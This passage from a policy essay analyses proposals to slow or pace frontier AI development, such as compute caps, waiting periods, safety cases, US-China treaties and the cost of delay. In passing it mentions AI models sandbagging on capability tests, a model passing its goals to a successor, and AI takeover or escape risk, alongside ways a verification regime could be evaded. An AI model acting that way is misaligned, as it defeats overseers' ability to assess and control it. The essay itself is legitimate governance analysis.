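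A jump also requires the restriction to lose its effect suddenly. AI Impacts argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments abruptly reverse it or companies evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. A regulator who let the cap double every six months would spread the sixfold increase in hardware over about 16 months. This answers the overhang argument well as long as the government can still enforce the cap while raising it, which it could not do if the pause collapsed.

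Other technologies offer little support for this argument. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had stalled and then rapidly caught up, and found no clear example. AI could still be different, because makers of phones, games and cars would keep paying for better chips during a pause.

### Limits on training runs

Supporters of a slowdown have proposed five main kinds of restriction, which differ in what they would still allow and in what an inspector would have to check.

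| Restriction | What it leaves free | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training compute | Better algorithms, new data, research by AI | How large each training run is |
| Cap on compute for AI research | Buying chips, serving customers | What every large computing job is for |
| Waiting period for new models | Buying chips, research with older models | Which model helped with which research |
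| Delay to a large training run | Research and other training | When the run starts |
| Halt until there is evidence of safety | Everything, once auditors accept the evidence | Whether the model is safe |

Training compute is the easiest of these inputs to check. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that few companies have enough of it to matter. However, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny, and a mistake does more harm when the threshold is used for a ban. A ban that catches a harmless model keeps everyone from having it, while an inspection only takes up some of the developer's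 time.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, including PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt AI development outright by restricting compute. It would combine limits built into chips, a register of chip owners, and controls on chip production and export. They accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a result that now takes 10²⁵ operations, a figure regulators often cite, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later.

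Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. This would keep the threshold roughly in line with capability, but each reduction would bring more companies and eventually universities under the rule. Compute would then be harder to police than it is now, when there are only a few big developers.

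### Limits on research compute

Besides training models, a company uses compute to try out ideas, generate data and run the AI agents that help its researchers. Lifland, a forecaster at Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, thinks a pause that ignores these uses is much less effective. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a government delays training runs but research continues, improvements accumulate until a run is approved, and then they all take effect at once. Somebody might also steal the improvements before then.

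In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), his colleagues Larsen and Dean propose to cap research itself. Their example is a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute each purpose uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean would then limit capability research to 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration through recursive self-improvement.

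A cut from 64 to 15 per cent is roughly fourfold. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so companies that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than one might expect, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. If a company's compute grows 2.5 times a year, a fourfold cut sets it back about a year and a half. This rough check suggests that the size of Larsen and Dean's estimate is plausible.

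It is hard to decide what counts as capability research. Better methods for making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit there are many edge cases. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, proposes a way to avoid this problem. Companies would have to devote perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose results and most of whose code they publish. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for it alone and share the benefits with all its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

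Companies could also use data to get around a cap. A company could serve a customer whose real business is using the model to write training examples, then buy those examples. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think auditors could limit the error in the published shares to about 6 per cent with extra safeguards against cheating. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent might actually be using 21 per cent.

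A research cap doesn't remove the hardware overhang either. When the cap ends, the chips that were serving customers can go back to research, which in Larsen and Dean's example would more than quadruple the compute for capability research. But researchers would have had less compute for finding new methods during the cap, so they would have fewer unused ideas to try on those chips.

Li Gan of Texas A&M University raises a different doubt, about whether compute for safety research has to come from capability research. Gan's economic model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares that source with compute that now serves customers, which can be diverted without delaying any new capability. In the baseline simulation, diverting customer compute early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent for someone who starts out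 more optimistic. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

If this held generally, it would seriously weaken the case for slowing down. However, Gan assumes a regulator who can delay each capability only up to a deadline and can take only a limited amount from customers, so the simulation doesn't test the long delays that many supporters of a pause want. The figures of 75 and 25 per cent are also starting assumptions. The model does show that a pause and a large increase in safety research are separate policies, and that a government could require the research without the pause.

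### Waiting periods and delayed runs

A waiting period restricts the labour of AI models. A day after Amodei proposed one of 60 to 90 days, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much difference this and two smaller measures would make:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
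|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third measure was a six-week delay to one pretraining run, like the one Anthropic had just announced. In Lifland's modelling, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

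The six-week delay achieves so little because it postpones a single run while the rest of the company's research continues. Researchers can use the time to improve the methods for that run. A waiting period applies again with every new model. It also affects the later milestone more, because by then AI would be doing more of the research and the company would have waited more times. But during each wait, the company keeps working with the previous model, which may be nearly as good.

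Lifland made generous assumptions. He assumed the 60–90 day rule would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significant ones. He also assumed the company would follow the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

The larger uncertainty is about how AI research works, and a key quantity is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, AI models that do research could keep speeding up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. If it is less than one, progress would slow unless companies added more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that work on this question has so far relied on flawed data and models. Forethought's *Will Compute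 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, which is that experiments need so much compute that extra AI researchers would soon have to wait for it.

The exact delays therefore deserve little confidence. Their order is more reliable, because a rule that applied to every new model would probably matter more than postponing one run. Lifland's group also wants much stronger restrictions than Amodei does, so low estimates for his measures help its case. But Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step, and even the 14-day version "non-negligible".

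A longer wait would do more. In the summer, the AI Futures Project suggested nine months. It expects such a rule to allow faster progress than its compute shares would at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels. The rule would also matter most if AI became very good at AI research, so people who doubt it will have little reason to object. Because a company could sell a model before using it for its own research, the public might see new capabilities before the company's researchers could use them.

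In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean say that capping the compute used for AI R&D is about as good as requiring a waiting period before deployment, or slightly better, and that ideally both would be used. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. They think the two are close enough in value that if one is clearly more feasible, campaigners should push for that one.

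ChinaTalk notes that holding a finished model back from the public doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, since the company can keep using the model to build the next one.

Outsiders would struggle to check a company's self-imposed waiting period. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research and that Anthropic decides what qualifies. A law could give that decision to an auditor. But the auditor would also need to know about all the company's computers, because a restricted model could run on an unreported one. For that reason, Lifland thinks nearly every proposal needs verified records of compute, including those that never mention compute.

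### Halts tied to evidence of safety

All these restrictions slow safe work as well as dangerous work. The safety standards Amodei prefers would avoid this. One way to apply such standards is through a *safety case*, a reasoned argument by the developer that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Unless outside auditors are convinced, the developer has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

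*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises two main objections. The first is that safety-case-based pacing assesses only whether using a particular model is dangerous. Even if a company keeps its model switched off, a thief who isn't subject to audits could steal the recipe for it. The second is that a company that plans to stop only when danger is close may be unable to stop in time.

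Westover's other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and their approval might do little except make dangerous work look respectable. Westover also mentions, as lesser problems, that regulators could favour some companies over others and that the halt could last too long.

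The burden of proof matters when tests are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released the model anyway. The testers' uncertainty would have been enough to stop the release if the law required proof of safety, but not if it required proof of danger. Westover expects real assessments to produce little strong evidence of risk even when the risk is high, so a law requiring proof of danger would rarely stop a release.

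The best defence of safety cases comes from Westover's own organisation, the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* had argued that a well-run safety-case system would be better than a fixed limit on compute. A fixed limit gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research. A safety case also gives a company a reason to choose a safer design, such as one whose reasoning people can read, even if it costs more. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the most useful response is to take that model out of service, which a general slowdown wouldn't require.

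The same document proposes a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the chance that each company's work over a given period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. Its example allows about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, the three companies' combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent risk the group thinks the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

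The two documents conflict less than their titles suggest. The earlier one warned that companies would press assessors to approve their models, and that a poor assessment scheme might crowd out rules that are harder to game. Westover still wants a science of risk assessment, but would slow AI development while people work on it, for example with a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute. This seems the stronger position for now, because a safety case can't be more reliable than the tests behind it.

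Others would keep the restrictions in reserve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be severely risky, and move resources away from them only if companies cross a threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a complete pause well. If it starts too early, researchers spend it studying models from which they can learn little about the dangerous ones. The essay instead recommends controls that a government can tighten or loosen: a hard cap on research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs in case companies evade the cap.

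### Measuring the frontier

Pacing AI development would mean adjusting its speed, which requires a way to measure it. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert objected to pacing because nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred it to a pause. Leicht (2026) similarly complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. He says this leads opponents to attack things supporters don't want, and supporters to promise benefits pacing wouldn't bring.

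Speed is harder to measure than level because it depends on the difference between two measurements. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some index, and each score is typically off by 2 points in either direction. Two models built three months apart should differ by 3 points. But if the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which is almost as large as the gain. A regulator could not tell from these scores whether a company had kept to a speed limit that quarter. Over two years the expected gain would be 24 points and the error would still be 2.8, but by then it would be too late to do much about a breach.

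Companies would also have a reason to make their models look weak. The AI Futures Project suggests using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, along with private tests that companies can't prepare for. It expects auditors to catch deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. That may work when a company has trained a model to fail, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

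Lambert's objection is strongest against rules that refer directly to capability. Amodei's waiting period starts when a company finishes a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide what counts as significant. A company could make a series of small improvements, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version avoids this problem by using the date a model finished training. A cap on research compute doesn't require measuring capability either, only counting chips and checking how they are used.

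But a regulator who uses dates or chips still has to choose the number, and that choice depends on how fast capabilities would otherwise grow. The driver in the title of Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is software improvement, which a count of chips leaves out. If software improves faster than the regulator expects, a 15 per cent cap may slow progress much less than planned, even if every company obeys it.

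## When only some countries or companies stop

Even if every American company obeyed a limit, developers elsewhere could carry on. Many critics who raise this point accept that AI is dangerous. They object that a pause would hold back the developers who are careful or within reach of the law and let everyone else catch up.

Within one country, a legislature can solve this problem by binding all the companies at once. Nobody can bind the companies in both the United States and China, so the argument is mostly about those two countries. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins".

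### The race as a game

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the reasoning behind such a race. Everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so a country that holds back still faces the danger its rival creates and probably gives up the prize.

Suppose two equally capable countries can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both countries. If a country wins by racing, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. The table gives the average result for the country making the choice.

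| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **Race** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of a pause often assume that the real race has the same structure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes that assumption. The numbers above come from its formula, with a low value for the harm from a catastrophe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

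Their model has four variables. Δ is the leading country's advantage in capability. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0, if the loser benefits just as much, to 1, if the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win. σ is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build one.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ. A country's expected result is then

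P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

Here *s* is the country's own level of safety and *r* is its rival's, and each is 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds from this. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A country does better by joining a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1,

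and better by pausing even while its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1.

The next table applies these conditions to several cases. Unless otherwise noted, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, as in the paper's first example.

| Situation | Lowest *C* at which it joins a rival's pause | Lowest *C* at which it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
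| Evenly matched, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, loser gets 30 per cent of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning | Any cost | 1.0 |
| That leader's rival | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In the first case, two governments that put *C* at 3 would each pause if they expected the other to pause, and race if they expected it to race. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, the situation where inspectors and diplomats can do the most good. When *C* is below 1.6, both countries race (Preemption), and when it is above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony).

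The last two rows are closer to the position of the United States and China. If both put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and its rival keeps racing, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. American critics of a pause fear this outcome. But in the model the leader pauses out of self-interest, because it would still win about two-thirds of the time and run less risk of catastrophe.

The paper argues that governments have begun to see a higher *C*. Most of its evidence is from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the founding of AI safety institutes. But a government that founds a safety institute may still be unwilling to fall behind a rival.

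Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. It has only two countries, which choose only once and can't choose to go slowly. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. A bigger problem is that a country that chooses a moratorium in the model can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. This makes pausing look better than a real halt, which might end with the safety problem unsolved. The model does refute the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it can't be used to determine *C*.

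### Leicht's case against a pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote *Press Play To Continue* a week after the data-centre bill appeared. Addressing people who already think *C* is very high, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause.

He starts from the claim that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Developers found the key techniques about as early as the hardware allowed, so a new idea can't produce a sudden jump without more chips. Only large, visible companies can build the best models. Several private companies lead the field, rather than one monopolist or a government, and they compete for staff and customers. Democracies also control most of the supply chain. If a pause ruined the investors, the industry might later regroup in an autocracy, or in a form that no longer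 depended on pleasing customers.

These advantages are real, but a pause would not threaten all of them equally. A halt to training could create the overhang that Leicht is glad does not exist now, while a halt to building data centres would let fewer chips accumulate. The supply chain is also hard to move because chip factories take years to build, so a one-year pause would leave most of them where they are. Leicht's worry is more serious for a ten-year pause.

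Leicht then considers the politics of passing a pause, which draws its support from the populist left and right, a coalition he calls a horseshoe. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill. But earlier causes that united such politicians, such as a cap on credit-card interest, mostly failed. Moderates can win favor with donors by condemning a pause, and moderate Democrats called the bill "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of its introduction.

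Some campaigners reply that a radical demand makes a milder one look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates share the radicals' aim, and that no such moderates existed. The second claim looks less true now, because by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress out of fear of losing control, a milder version of what the campaigners want. But they cannot pass laws, and the attack on Hugging Face may have influenced them more than the campaign did.

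If the coalition succeeded, Leicht expects it would write a bad law. People worried about jobs, electricity bills and concentrated wealth have larger lobbies than people worried about extinction, so they would win the arguments over details. Congress might pass a pause without controls on exporting chips, or slow the release of models without restricting how companies use them internally. Politicians who wanted a victory before the presidential primaries would leave the treaty for later.

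The bill partly supports Leicht's argument, because its approval rule already leaves out models that companies use only internally. But it does include export controls, which he thinks bargaining might remove. He also thinks the whole bill is unlikely to pass, which makes a bad law a smaller risk than his essay sometimes suggests. However, he argues that even a failed campaign can make good AI policy a partisan issue.

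Finally, Leicht argues that this partial law would be worse than none. If only the United States stopped, computing power, money and researchers would gather in other countries, where American voters have no say. Export controls would not address chips already abroad or supply chains that move over time. A treaty would need nearly every country to join, because one that refused could attract the whole industry. Leicht thinks the United States has too little goodwill among its allies and too little leverage over China to arrange such a treaty quickly.

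He would rather start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, while governments hire people who understand what the companies report. A closely supervised market for independent assessment would come next. Governments would then pass narrow laws to fix whatever the assessors found. He thinks this could take months to years. The plan keeps the United States ahead, but restrictions come last and could arrive too late if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away.

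Supporters of a treaty accept part of Leicht's argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a worldwide halt. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Such a pause could be better or worse than nothing, depending on what Chinese companies could do without American companies to follow.

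### What an American slowdown would do to China

The usual objection assumes that China would keep its present speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. The cyclist would lose that shelter by overtaking.

Chinese companies benefit from American companies' work in several ways. In *distillation*, they train their models on the answers of more capable American models. They can also wait a few months and buy training data at a fraction of the original price, or copy methods that American researchers have already shown to work. Some may also benefit from espionage.

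ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind the United States in AI and would be about 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. It draws on two sources. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. According to IFP, a think tank, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

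These figures are rough. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold their best ones back, so ChinaTalk suggests adding two months to the lead. Converting compute into time is also uncertain. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. Limits on inputs, such as research compute or the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Delays to public release would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The American companies would lose sales, though their Chinese rivals would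 not necessarily gain them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may be able to regulate without waiting for an agreement.

This is a strong reply to people who think any slowdown would let China win the race, because slowing the leader would also slow the follower. It is a weaker defense of a complete halt, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up. They would then keep advancing, though more slowly, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it alone halted for years.

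Release delays would do less to slow China if American companies managed to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the gap with China should widen even without release delays, and the United States would have more room to slow down.

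Some evidence of China's dependence appeared in November 2026, when a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a source says that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access completely. Another developer, Zhipu, had already missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because of American safeguards against distillation. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains its recent gains.

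The effect would also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those chips can handle long training runs. If they can, China will depend less on American hardware, and ChinaTalk's estimates will need revising.

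China may also choose to become less dependent. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but could hardly put ByteDance ahead. A company that stops distilling might fall further behind now but be harder to slow down later.

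### How large a lead is enough

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But the same lead can also seem like a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of China is more psychological than technical. People see that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and conclude that it will win, though it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. They notice famous researchers returning to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born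 AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

Some caution about slowing down is reasonable, since published tests can't reveal a secret project. But a government that will slow down only if it has a large enough lead should say how large that lead must be. Otherwise the condition can never be met, and the government will just have a larger lead to protect.

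The Chinese government criticized the call for pacing. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests. According to TechRadar, China called the appeals part of a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, so China's reply is poor evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits.

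Chinese regulators have slowed their own companies before. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the testing companies must now do concerns political and social content. The episode shows Beijing can delay a release, but it gives little evidence about whether Beijing would stop training to avoid losing control of AI.

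### A verified halt

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement for countries that don't trust each other. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, and nearly every other country would eventually join. The agreement would set two limits on training, measured in total operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
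| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could perhaps do some of the checking later.

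A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, 16 of them would pass 10²² operations in less than three weeks but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but could not quickly train a forbidden model.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection, as they would any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Such research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips, because researchers can exchange ideas without using an unusual amount of electricity.

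The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that the political will for it does not exist. They also say that the United States and China could not make the halt work alone. Without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is the same as Leicht's objection, though a two-year delay would be useful.

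### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different bargain, called Plan A, and presents it as a detailed scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare their computing power and stop training new models for a time, while people keep using existing ones. Training then resumes slowly under "total research transparency". Companies publish their methods but keep their weights secret, so each government can see what the other's companies are doing and object. AI stays at roughly the level of the best human experts for most of the 2030s, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, and superintelligence is allowed from 2040.

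The AI Futures Project decided against a permanent halt because it expects any treaty to collapse eventually. It worries more that a pause would end suddenly than that it would never end, as some critics fear. Its example is the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after about thirty years. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the group as saying that people should prefer a halt, which it calls Plan S, if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable models would add danger without helping much with safety.

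Plan A's fallback is to destroy computing power if the deal breaks down. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. China could likewise move to seize the American centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions switches with which each side could disable the other's chips. The group calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction".

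In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that making data centres easy to attack may encourage somebody to attack them. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter a first strike because they can survive one, whereas the owner of a data centre that can't survive has a reason to act first, even on a false alarm. This is a serious flaw in the fallback, which the rest of Plan A depends on because the plan allows both countries to build far more data centres than they have now. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, accepts that this expansion makes sense only if verification and destruction are both reliable and if secret projects are a serious threat. If MIRI's halt collapsed, there would be fewer chips to fight over.

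Other critics compared Plan A's rules for chips to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that American regulators already treat medicines such as Xanax in a similar way, requiring factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and accept inspections. This is a fair answer for companies that own enormous data centres, but it is less convincing for MIRI's stricter limit, which would affect a university department with 17 chips.

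Neither agreement has to come first. Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute might gain a year, which they would use to put Plan A or Plan S in place. They say the extra year alone would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. If the United States adopted the cap and the talks then failed, it would have the partial policy that Leicht warns about, though by ChinaTalk's estimates it would probably still be ahead.

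IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes work that would be useful whether or not a slowdown follows. It recommends that the US government speed up the development of verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. It also recommends extending the United States' lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. A larger lead might persuade Beijing to negotiate, since it would have more to fear from an unrestricted race. But if Washington widens the lead by cutting off China's supply of chips, Beijing may see a proposal for joint limits as another attempt to keep China behind.

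## The cost of waiting and the risk of a permanent ban

The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues drafted could last for decades. About 170,000 people would die every day during it, as they do now, mostly from disease and old age. If a safe superintelligence could have cured them, they would have died because of the halt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate about AI risk, develops this objection in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building AI to a heart patient's choice about dangerous surgery, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation.

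Other critics worry more that a pause would never end. In that case people would lose the benefits of advanced AI for good.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose successful AI would prevent nearly all deaths and failed AI would kill everyone. Let *p*₀ be the risk of failure if developers launch it now, and *p*₁ the risk if they wait a year. From the standpoint of people alive today, waiting pays when

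(1 − *p*₁)(1 − 0.0075) > 1 − *p*₀.

The left side is the share of them expected to survive both the year and the launch. If *p*₀ is 20 per cent, the right side is 0.8, and *p*₁ has to be below 1 − 0.8/0.9925, or about 19.4 per cent. Waiting a year must therefore cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

That is only 3 per cent of the original risk, so anyone who expects a year of safety research to achieve much should favour waiting. The case for waiting is weaker if, as Belrose thinks, a pause would stall the research, or if less careful developers would take the lead, because *p*₁ could then be higher than *p*₀.

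If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a one-year pause would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even this figure overstates the harm of waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old. A treatment might give an 85-year-old three more years, while a catastrophe would take decades from a child. People would also keep the AI they already have during a pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

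Counting future generations makes a larger difference. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a year's delay would do them little harm. Suppose there would be ten future people for every person now alive, roughly 600 years of births at today's rate. If they count equally, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.05.

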